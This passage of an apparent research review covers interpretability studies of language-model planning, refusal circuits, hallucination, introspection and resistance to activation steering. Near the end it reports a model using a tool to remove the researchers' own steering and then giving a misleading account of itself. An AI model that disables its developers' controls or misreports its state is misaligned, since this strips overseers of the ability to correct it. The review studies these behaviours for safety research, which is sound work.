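Haiku's plan for a particular word has also been hard to reproduce. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the ending between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they could shift the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The open models seem to plan for a sound more strongly than for a particular word.

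### Writing towards the rhyme

A plan should also affect the words that lead up to the goal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes this in its definition of planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might represent "Austin" early, but it doesn't need that representation to write "is".

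They found both kinds of planning in a simple grammar task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen-3 models usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and earlier words in the second line also changed. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers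 removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme equally often, so the changes had not helped.

Maar and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with a different test. They deleted the first line as well as the last word, then asked the model to fill in the ending with no sign that the text came from a poem. All 23 models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

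Both studies included Qwen3, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to steer, which supplied the rhyme directly and left little for the wording to add. Without the first line, even a slight lean in the wording toward a rhyming word shows up. But some of that lean could arise without a plan, because a model that keeps writing until a rhyming word fits will also stop where that word is likely.

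These models may prepare only the last few words of a line. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that did this, such as one for "night" that led a model to write "in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs steered with such features contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it. The evidence that a model writes a whole line towards one chosen word still comes mainly from Haiku. Planning increased with model size in the open models, so larger current models may plan further ahead than any tested here.

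### Adapting to a plan and correcting it

Anthropic calls the couplet result "adaptive flexibility", since the model can change its approach when the intended outcome changes. This is a fair description, but it is different from correcting an error. The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet. When researchers injected "green", Haiku used the word as it would have used its own and built a sensible line around it. The line no longer rhymed, even though "grab it" was still in the text and available to the model's attention heads. If the model had compared the new plan with the first line and acted on the mismatch, it should usually have gone back to a rhyme.

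A wrong word in the text can have a similar effect. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left" and forced the wrong verb before the answer. The small models ignored the verb and gave the right number, even if that meant writing "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion weights were much less accurate. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1", which was grammatical but incorrect. But Gemma3 27B, another large model, never answered "1" when Maar and colleagues forced "is" in similar questions, such as one about 7 keys of which 4 were lost.

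The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is a better candidate for recovery. The researchers removed the model's best option, and the new line still rhymed and made sense, so the switch is a recovery in the neutral sense. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes "habit" as the next top choice, so it resembles a backup head.

However, the model doesn't need to detect a loss to fall back on a second candidate. The features for "habit" were already active before the suppression, so removing the strongest candidate left "habit" as the strongest. Time also reports that when the researchers suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself, the line ended in "jaguar". The fallback kept the rhyme only while the rhyme feature was intact, and the model did not rebuild the rhyme from the words "grab it".

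One objection is that the experiment makes detection unusually hard. A model can notice that its text departs from its plan only if it still has the plan, and here the researchers had replaced it. Two later studies support this objection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers put an out-of-place word into Claude Opus 4.1's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. By default, the model called the word an accident. If they had injected the word's concept into the model's activations from before the word, it tended to accept the word as intended. Injecting it after the word did not have a similar effect.

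*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used a related test in which the model answered a question and then reported whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The cached activations for the user's message held the intended topic. Overwriting them could make the model report interference when it had written everything itself, or miss text that someone else had written.

These results suggest that some models can detect a mismatch between their text and an earlier intention. When researchers replace a model's plan, the text matches the replacement, so this check detects no mismatch. The couplet experiment is therefore weak evidence that models can't detect errors in general, though it is better evidence that Haiku did not check this plan against the rhyme the user had asked for.

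### An experiment to separate the two readings

To separate fallback from error detection, researchers would need a model in which they can replace the planned word. Haiku would suit this, and Gemma-3-27B might do for changes of rhyme. They would begin by sampling many second lines without any intervention. Suppose 60% end in "rabbit", 30% in "habit" and 10% in other words. If suppressing "rabbit" only removes that option, the remaining endings should keep their proportions:

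expected share of "habit" = 0.30 / (1 − 0.60) = 75%

Fallback alone could explain a result near 75%. A result clearly different from 75% would show that the suppression had some other effect, but it would not be enough to show that the model had detected an error.

Next, the researchers would insert words at the line break, some that rhyme with the first line and some that don't, matched for how well they fit the topic. They would steer at that one token and then leave the model alone. A return to the correct rhyme after "green" would still not be enough. When Hanna and Ameisen kept the partly written steered lines but switched the steering off, the Qwen-3 models gave the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The first line was still in the context, so the models could simply look up the sound at the end. (The test used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, which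 raises the figure.)

The decisive step would be to look for a direction in the activations that signals the mismatch itself. It should appear midway through the line when the planned word fails to rhyme, including for words not used to find it, and stay inactive when the prompt asks for unrhymed verse. If the model returned to the rhyme less often once this direction was removed, those returns would depend on it. The researchers would also add the direction while the model was writing towards "rabbit", which does rhyme. If the model detects errors, it should then abandon "rabbit" more often than it does after a random disturbance of the same size. If neither intervention had an effect, fallback and a second look at the first line would be the simpler explanation.

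## A refusal that fails and a refusal that comes late

In the couplet experiment, researchers caused the fault they were studying. Claude 3.5 Haiku also makes mistakes without interference, and Lindsey and colleagues traced two such cases. In one, the model gave a false answer when it should have said that it didn't know. In the other, it began to answer a harmful request and then refused.

### The default refusal

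Haiku's tendency to admit ignorance comes from training. When the researchers gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The model has no information about a Michael Batkin, but a sport's name is the most likely continuation. In the chat format, where Anthropic has trained it to avoid such guesses, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

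The attribution graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly to apologise. Features that are active on chat prompts in general directly activate the "can't answer" group, so refusal is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal, and these also seem to switch on whenever a name appears.

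With only these parts, the model would decline every question. But when asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball", because features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The refusal therefore overrides the guess only if nothing inhibits the refusal. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small similarly take effect when another part of the network stops inhibiting them.

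Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the model. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty.

However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity on these prompts. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

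### A false title for a familiar name

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy is a well-known deep learning researcher and this is a famous paper in his field, but he did not write it. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the Haiku study, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

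The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, so the default refusal stood. Several of the features active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group even though the model lacked the fact it needed. With the refusal suppressed, a famous paper from the right field was a plausible guess.

The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, but a correct answer depends on whether the model can recall a particular fact about that person. Familiarity and recall usually occur together, so the circuit works for Batkin and Jordan. It fails when the model recognises a name but knows too little about the person.

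As the researchers inhibited the misfiring features more strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually Haiku declined to name a paper. The refusal circuit therefore still worked, but recognition had switched it off. The correction came from the researchers rather than the model, since they already knew that the title was false and chose which features to suppress.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling the circuit self-knowledge. It may reflect a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the names in the question, and the Karpathy error is evidence that it is a guess.

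### Known and unknown names in other models

Similar features exist in other models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested two Gemma 2 models on the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The best "unknown" feature in the smaller model was active on "Michael Joordan", with an extra "o", and on the film title "20 Angry Men".

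Steering showed that these features can change the model's behavior. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Preventing the network from writing in that direction removed many of its usual refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector, so these interventions were strong too. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

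The features came from the base model, before chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training connected refusals to an existing familiarity signal. They also found that the "unknown" direction makes later attention heads attend less to the name. Some of these heads normally retrieve facts about the named entity, so the signal affects recall as well as the decision to refuse.

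Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a similar effect in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, by steering it along a single familiarity direction in one layer. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to 0%. Of the twelve models in the study, this was the only one that refused without steering.

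A model can have the familiarity signal without using it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with famous, obscure and invented names. Measurements taken before the first word of the answer separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented, the models refused twice and hedged once.

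Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. Under strict grading, the largest Polish model gave fully correct answers about only 19 of 42 famous athletes. The measurements that separated famous names from invented ones well were much less reliable at separating the model's correct answers from its false ones. In many of these errors, as in the Karpathy case, the name was familiar but the model made up the details.

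A model may still have some information about an upcoming error before it answers. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that another Gemma model had answered. One feature, which is otherwise active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, tended to differ in activation between correct and incorrect answers before the answer began. It separated them with an AUC of 0.73, which is better than chance but too weak to decide reliably which answers to withhold.

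Training a model to refuse more often has had limited success with errors about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on real knowledge of the subject from those that don't. It reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of the knowledge-based kind led to refusals on only 33% of new cases of that kind. Fine-tuning on the other kind led to refusals on 28% of those same cases. The proposed reason is that the activations behind knowledge-based errors differ from subject to subject, so the model has no common pattern to learn.

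### Models that answer by default

Unlike Haiku, Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default and refuse only as an exception. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 factual questions. It answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147, and every refusal was on a question about events after its training data ended. Kazei found a feature that promotes the opening words of a refusal, but none that marks false answers in general. Llama 3.2 3B is more like Haiku, since it refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to training after the base model was complete.

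Steering a model towards refusal may change only the first few words of its reply. Kazei steered Qwen on 30 questions it had answered incorrectly. At the highest strength, all 30 replies began with words typical of its refusals, such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Starting the reply with those words, without changing any activations, led to about the same share of refusals. Steering was more effective in Gemma 2 2B, where very high strength turned 87% of the wrong answers into refusals.

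The steering direction controls whether Qwen starts to refuse, but it can't supply facts the model lacks. Steering away from refusal at the highest strength turned 77% of Qwen's former refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of its correct answers stayed correct.

A reply that declines to answer can still contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) examined 64 replies in which models abstained from answering questions about nonexistent concepts. In 17.2% of them, the model also made false claims or referred to other things that don't exist.

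Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the competition between answering and abstaining in ten models from five families. They used the logits just before the first token of the reply:

margin = highest logit of a token that starts an answer − highest logit of a token that starts an abstention

If the strongest answering token has a logit of 12 and the strongest abstaining token has 9, the margin is 3 and the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Unanswerable questions usually had lower margins than answerable ones, so the models had some information about the difference. But the margin still favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one model to 41% in another.

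The researchers then looked for the attention heads and MLPs that produce this margin. Those that promote answering were more common in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining came later. Even when a model correctly abstained, the margin grew in favour of answering through the first 80% of the layers and then fell sharply. When it wrongly answered, the margin fell later and by too little to make the model abstain.

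This looks like a correction within a single forward pass, and interventions partly support this. Removing the components that promote abstention changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. Strengthening them reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but increased wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate the false answers.

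The two studies measured different things, so this result need not conflict with Haiku's default refusal. Nguyen and colleagues added up each component's direct effect on the first token over many questions, while the Haiku graphs trace particular features on a few prompts. A model could have "can't answer" features that are on by default and still build up support for an answer in its early layers. The studies also looked at different errors. Karpathy has written papers, so the request for a title has a correct answer, which Haiku missed. Nguyen and colleagues tested answerable questions but did not study wrong answers to them.

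A small external classifier was trained on questions that people had labelled as answerable or unanswerable, with the contributions of these components as separate inputs. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. The models therefore contained some of the information needed for a better decision but did not use it.

### A refusal in the middle of an answer

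In the late refusal, Haiku received a request for dangerous instructions that did not state its topic outright. It wrote the name of the topic and began to comply, but after the first sentence it wrote "However" and refused to give details.

The attribution graph indicates that the model had no representation of the forbidden topic as a whole before the word was in the text. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model could not have recognised the harmful request before then.

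Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. Two features that might signal a harmful request were then active at only about 30% and 10% of their level on a plainly worded version of the request. The researchers hypothesize that the model had represented the topic and the request for instructions separately, and that its attention heads had not yet combined them. As the model started to answer, it restated the request in its own words. Features for the combined idea then reached roughly 80% of their level on the plain version and activated the harmful-request features.

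To test the hypothesis, the researchers activated one of the combined features earlier, on the word that named the topic. They set it to ten times its later level, and the model could then refuse immediately. Features that respond to the topic in more general contexts only raised the chance of a refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%. The refusal depended on connecting the topic with a request for instructions.

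Once the combined features were active, the model could still have stopped complying before the end of the sentence. Right after it restated the request, it had about a 5% chance of breaking off and refusing. One word later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving the details. After the next word, the model was very likely to continue until the sentence or clause ended. These figures come from a single prompt. When the researchers changed that prompt slightly, the model was very likely to refuse right after restating the request.

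The model became much more likely to switch to refusing when it started a new sentence. Before that point, its tendency to keep the sentence grammatical and consistent competed with the refusal. In the graph, "new sentence" features combine with harmful-request features to promote "However". Other refusal features promote a more direct reply beginning with "I" and lower the score of "However".

The graph identifies what the switch to refusing depends on, but not how the attention heads produce it. When the researchers switched off the "new sentence" features but held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly still refused, but without the "However". When they also let the attention patterns change, whether Haiku refused at all depended on those features. The features therefore seem to affect the refusal mainly through attention.

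*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other models also tended to refuse only after finishing their sentence. This fits the timing in Haiku but can't confirm the circuit behind it. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can refuse earlier. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that holding the reasoning text fixed made it much easier to predict whether four such models would refuse. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether they refused.

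### The evidence available to the model

When Haiku restated the request, it added to the text a clear version of what the prompt had expressed indirectly. Its attention heads could then attend to these words, which activated features that normally lead to a refusal. If a researcher had typed the same words in the model's place, the next forward pass would have produced the same activations. So the ordinary refusal circuit can produce the late refusal once the request is easier to recognise, without identifying the sentence as the model's own mistake.

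The wrongly attributed paper title also became part of the text, but it did not make the error easier to spot, because Karpathy could plausibly have written a deep-learning paper. To notice the mistake, the model would have had to recall that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote the paper and compare their names with the one in the question. Lindsey and colleagues report no such correction. However, their published excerpt ends after the title, and they explain only why the model answered at all, so the case doesn't establish that Haiku would have failed to catch the error if asked to check.

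Researchers could test this in the same way as the wrong sum 398, by replacing the false title with a real one and comparing how often the model retracts each. If it retracted both equally often, that would suggest a general tendency to retract paper titles rather than detection of the false one.

Neither case involves learning from an error. Haiku's ability to refuse was in its weights before the conversation began. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the base model learned about many separate kinds of harm, and that later training connected them to general harmful-request features. Researchers can also train models to abandon an unsafe answer they have started, but the graph doesn't show whether Haiku's late refusal came from such training. The late refusal doesn't change the chance that the same prompt will produce an unsafe first sentence in a new conversation. If the software displays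 each word as the model produces it, the user has already read that sentence before the refusal appears.

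## A steered model that returns to the question

Haiku refused late, after writing a sentence that made the request clearer than the prompt had. Nothing outside the model was pushing it to comply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which researchers steer a model towards an unrelated concept until the answer ends. If the model returns to the question, it does so while still being steered.

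### Steering at every token

The researchers used 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability, organise a closet or make an omelette. For each answer they picked a random sparse-autoencoder feature, excluding those the question would activate anyway and those for abstract topics. While the model wrote, they added the feature's direction, multiplied by a strength b, to the residual stream at every token.

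If b is too low, the answer barely changes, and if it is too high, the model writes gibberish. The researchers set b separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave the scores and split an answer into attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right".

In one run, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to explain how to calculate probability while they steered it towards a feature for body positions. According to Hodgeson (2026), in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, it wrote: "There are several ways to calculate probability depending on the position of the bodies." It went on to discuss standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Hodgeson,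 who writes for AE Studio, the company where most of the researchers work, says the second attempt completely ignored the distraction. That is a little too generous, because the second attempt also contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

McKenzie and colleagues call such a recovery *endogenous steering resistance* (ESR). Their main measure, the ESR rate, is the share of answers in which the model restarts and improves on its first attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in fewer than 1%. Four other judge models regraded a sample of the answers, and all ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest.

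When the researchers ran the same questions without steering, they found no restarts in 7,892 answers, so Llama-3.3-70B doesn't normally write "wait" on questions like these. The effect also doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, because the model restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 answers with steering directions taken from the titles of random Wikipedia articles.

### Internal monitoring or reading the text

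Steering disturbs the activations, which then produce off-topic text, so a restart could be a response to the disturbance or to the text. On the *internal monitoring* account, the model has some information about the disturbance beyond what its words reveal. On the *text-reading* account, the attention heads pick up a question about probability and an answer about sitting and lying down, and the model restarts as it would if someone else had written that answer.

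McKenzie and colleagues tested whether off-topic text alone is enough to make the model restart its answer. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that the model had written under steering, put each passage at the start of a new reply to the same question, and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% of replies after the shortest passages and in 11.3% to 13.5% after the longer ones. In steered runs on the same questions, it restarted in 2% to 3%. This steered rate is below the 7.4% in the main experiment because the test required long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

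This shows that a model can restart without disturbed activations. It also suggests that steering makes recovery harder, since the model restarted less often and less successfully when steered. The steered runs may still involve some additional internal signal, but their restart rate gives no reason to assume one. The comparison is somewhat rough because the researchers did not keep the steered counts for each passage length.

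The other control examines why the model often stays with the question after the restart, even though the steering is still on. This may simply be because a model tends to continue text in the way it began, so one on-topic sentence makes another more likely. The researchers took 447 successful recoveries and compared the average scores of text written under steering in three conditions. With no earlier text to continue, the model scored 8.7. When they gave it an on-topic passage of matching length, its continuation scored 30.4, a gain of 21.8 points before rounding. The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5, a gain of 45.8 over the first condition.

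Simple continuation therefore accounts for less than half of the gain. In a lay summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the researchers conclude that the model's own off-topic text often triggers the restart, but simple continuation can't fully explain why the model then stays on topic.

The gap between 21.8 and 45.8 does not measure internal monitoring, though. The model's own correction follows an admission that it made a mistake, which stays in the context and may work like an instruction to stick to the question. The researchers also selected episodes in which the correction had already succeeded, which raises the score for the model's own text. A more direct test would keep the steering on, replace the off-topic words with on-topic ones as they appear, and count the restarts. Any increase over unsteered answers would point to a signal that isn't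 in the text.

### Features that contribute to restarts

To look for the mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled 38 unsteered answers so that each followed the wrong question. They then searched for features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. They found 26, which they call "off-topic detectors", although only about half were clearly more active on the mismatched pairs. The features' labels range from hesitation and uncertainty to document formatting.

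Setting all 26 features to zero during steering reduced restarts by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. When the researchers removed random sets of 26 features with similar activity, successful restarts rose slightly, to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. The reduction is therefore specific to the selected features.

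Because the search had used the same 38 questions as the main experiment, the researchers repeated the ablation on 20 new ones, with about 239 answers per condition. The ESR rate fell from 5.0% (12 successes) to 3.8% (9) when they removed all 26 features, to 3.3% (8) when they removed only the features that were more active on mismatched pairs, and to 2.9% (7) when they removed only the others. These counts are too small to rank the groups. Still, if the features were simple detectors of off-topic text, removing those that are less active on it should have made no difference. The researchers do not call the set a clearly understood detection circuit.

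Hodgeson reports that 73% of successful restarts survived the ablation, which leaves most of the effect unexplained. Some of the unexplained part may come from other components compensating for the missing features, as in the Hydra effect.

In 146 successful recoveries, the features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in 50 answers without a restart, and their activity began to fall before the words of the correction appeared. McKenzie and colleagues take this as a sign of an internal monitoring process. But they had found the features by giving an unsteered model answers that visibly didn't match the questions, so we would expect the same features to become active whenever the model reads its own off-topic text. The ablation shows that the features contribute to restarts, but not whether they respond to anything besides the text itself. Removing them in the unsteered runs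 that began with off-topic text would show whether those restarts depend on them too.

### Attempting a correction and succeeding

The ESR rate is the product of two quantities:

ESR rate = share of answers with a restart × share of restarts that improve the answer

Llama-3.3-70B attempted to correct itself in 7.4% of responses and succeeded in 51% of those attempts, so it successfully corrected 3.8% of all responses. Removing the 26 features lowered the attempt rate to 5.5% but left the success rate at 51%, which reduced successful corrections to 2.8% of responses.

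McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed that it was going off topic. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that helped stayed about the same, at 47%. The instruction did little to improve the first attempts, so the model still went off topic.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour into Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely restarts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example answers that go off topic, contain an admission of this and then start again. One begins by explaining how to add fractions and drifts to Roman aqueducts. The researchers trained the small model only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would learn to correct itself without learning to stray. They mixed these examples with normal answers, in proportions from 10% to 90%, and readjusted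 the steering strength for every trained version. Versions trained on a higher proportion of correction examples restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that real self-monitoring may require more than imitating its outward form. They also mention that steering may limit the success of any second attempt because it is still active while the model writes one. The control with off-topic passages supports this second explanation, at least for the 70B model, whose success rate nearly doubled without steering. So a flat success rate in the small model doesn't show that it restarts blindly.

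It is hard to say how much the steering strength matters. In a separate sweep, the researchers applied the same ten strengths to all features. The share of restarts that helped peaked at 83%, at a strength somewhat below the usual one, but no strength produced more than about six restarts.

The training was the only one of these changes that altered the weights, and it used errors that another model had invented. An ordinary recovery does not alter the weights, so it has no effect on the model's next answer.

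### Detecting an inserted concept

The internal monitoring account would be more plausible if models could detect a disturbance before it affected their words. Lindsey tested this in Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He told the model that researchers could insert a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To insert "dust", for example, he recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations while it answered.

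A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before writing the word, and then named it correctly. Lindsey calls this requirement *internality*, and it excludes a model that works out the insertion by reading its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an insertion. Inserting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

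One of the failures looks much like the restarts in Llama. Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing and began to describe its mental state as normal, but the word "amphitheaters" appeared in the sentence. It then wrote "wait, that's odd" and reported an inserted thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey does not count this correct report as introspection because the word was already in the text.

Nobody had told Llama that researchers might be steering it. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the insertion. Even a model that can detect an inserted concept may therefore rarely do so without such an explanation.

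Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen reported an insertion in up to 53.9% of trials at the best layer and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither reported one in control trials. But the models named the right concept in at most about 14% of trials at any layer, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

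Some of the positive answers are doubtful. At one of the settings with the clearest detection, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and answered yes in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the real question. But at many other layers, Qwen reported an insertion in another model as often as in itself. A bias towards "yes" on this kind of question better explains that result.

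*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects an inserted concept. A group of "gate" features makes the model deny an insertion by default, and an inserted concept activates earlier features that suppress those gates. This resembles the default refusal in Haiku. Training to refuse seems to mask part of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction behind refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also tested OLMo-3.1-32B at successive stages of training and found that it distinguished insertions from control trials only after a stage that trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

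In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between activations and output. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that a concept had been inserted earlier in its context, although its residual stream carried clear signs of the insertion. Those signs weakened in the final layers. When the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of insertions it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

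The activations of several models contain a signal that internal monitoring could use, but it may not help a model resist steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report inserted concepts, and the best one detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often than they had before fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

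The experiment shows that a model can reliably report steering and still follow it. Noticing an error and then giving a better answer are separate abilities, whether the error is in the text or in the activations. The experiment doesn't prove that detection weakens resistance, because the fine-tuning also did general damage. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Also, before the training, strong steering often made the models produce gibberish, which did not count as the intended wrong answer.

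### One model, and only spoken corrections

McKenzie and colleagues found a substantial effect in only one of five models. That model was the largest, but it was also trained differently and has 80 layers, compared with 46 in the largest Gemma, so they can't tell whether size, training or number of layers explains the effect. They steered this model at layer 33 because that gave clearer results, although its features came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50. This choice could have favoured it in the comparison. Hodgeson mentions a grant from the UK AI Security Institute to test more models and safety-critical uses.

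The count also includes only corrections that the model announces, so an answer that drifts back to the question without a "wait" counts as a single attempt. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure these unannounced recoveries with another judge prompt and checked it against a person's ratings of 40 answers. The person gave an average of only 3.3 to the answers that the judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. Some of these answers had never left the topic. The researchers did not use this measure for their quantitative claims.

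A model may also resist steering silently, inside the forward pass. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that normal activations lie in separate "basins", and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back towards one of them. Steering would then succeed only if it pushed the activation into a different basin. This pull would be closer to self-repair than to self-correction, and counting restarts would not detect it. The ESR experiment would also hide some of it, because the researchers adjusted the steering until first attempts scored poorly. If a model silently resisted weak steering, they would have steered it harder. The 3.8% therefore measures how often Llama-3.3-70B openly recovers once steering has taken effect, not how resistant it is overall.

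### Resistance to harmful and beneficial steering

Resistance to steering could make a model safer or less safe. An attacker with access to the activations might steer a model towards harmful answers, and a model that returns to its task would be harder to manipulate. But developers also use steering to make models more truthful or less toxic, and the same resistance could counteract this. McKenzie and colleagues describe both effects and suggest that the model corrects deviations whether or not they are beneficial.

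Their experiments steered only towards irrelevant topics, so they don't establish either effect. Some beneficial steering also appears to work on Llama-3.3-70B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering restored the model's honest behaviour when a malicious system prompt had told it to be dishonest.

The text-reading account may explain this, because an honest answer to a question about probability is still about probability and so contains no mismatch to trigger a restart. On this account, self-repair also gives limited protection against attacks. If an attacker steers a model towards complying with a harmful request, the answer stays on topic, and a mechanism that responds to changes of subject may have nothing to correct. The model would then restart only if it treated the content as harmful, as Haiku did in its late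 refusal.

A model with access to tools may be able to remove steering itself, rather than only write "wait". In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed their steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns when steered strongly along a direction for negative valence (roughly, unpleasant as opposed to pleasant states), compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. In one turn, it removed the steering and also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. A developer who relies on steering as a safeguard would therefore need to keep such controls out of the model's reach, and could not rely on the model's own account to learn whether it was resisting.

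## Reasoning models that stop and go back

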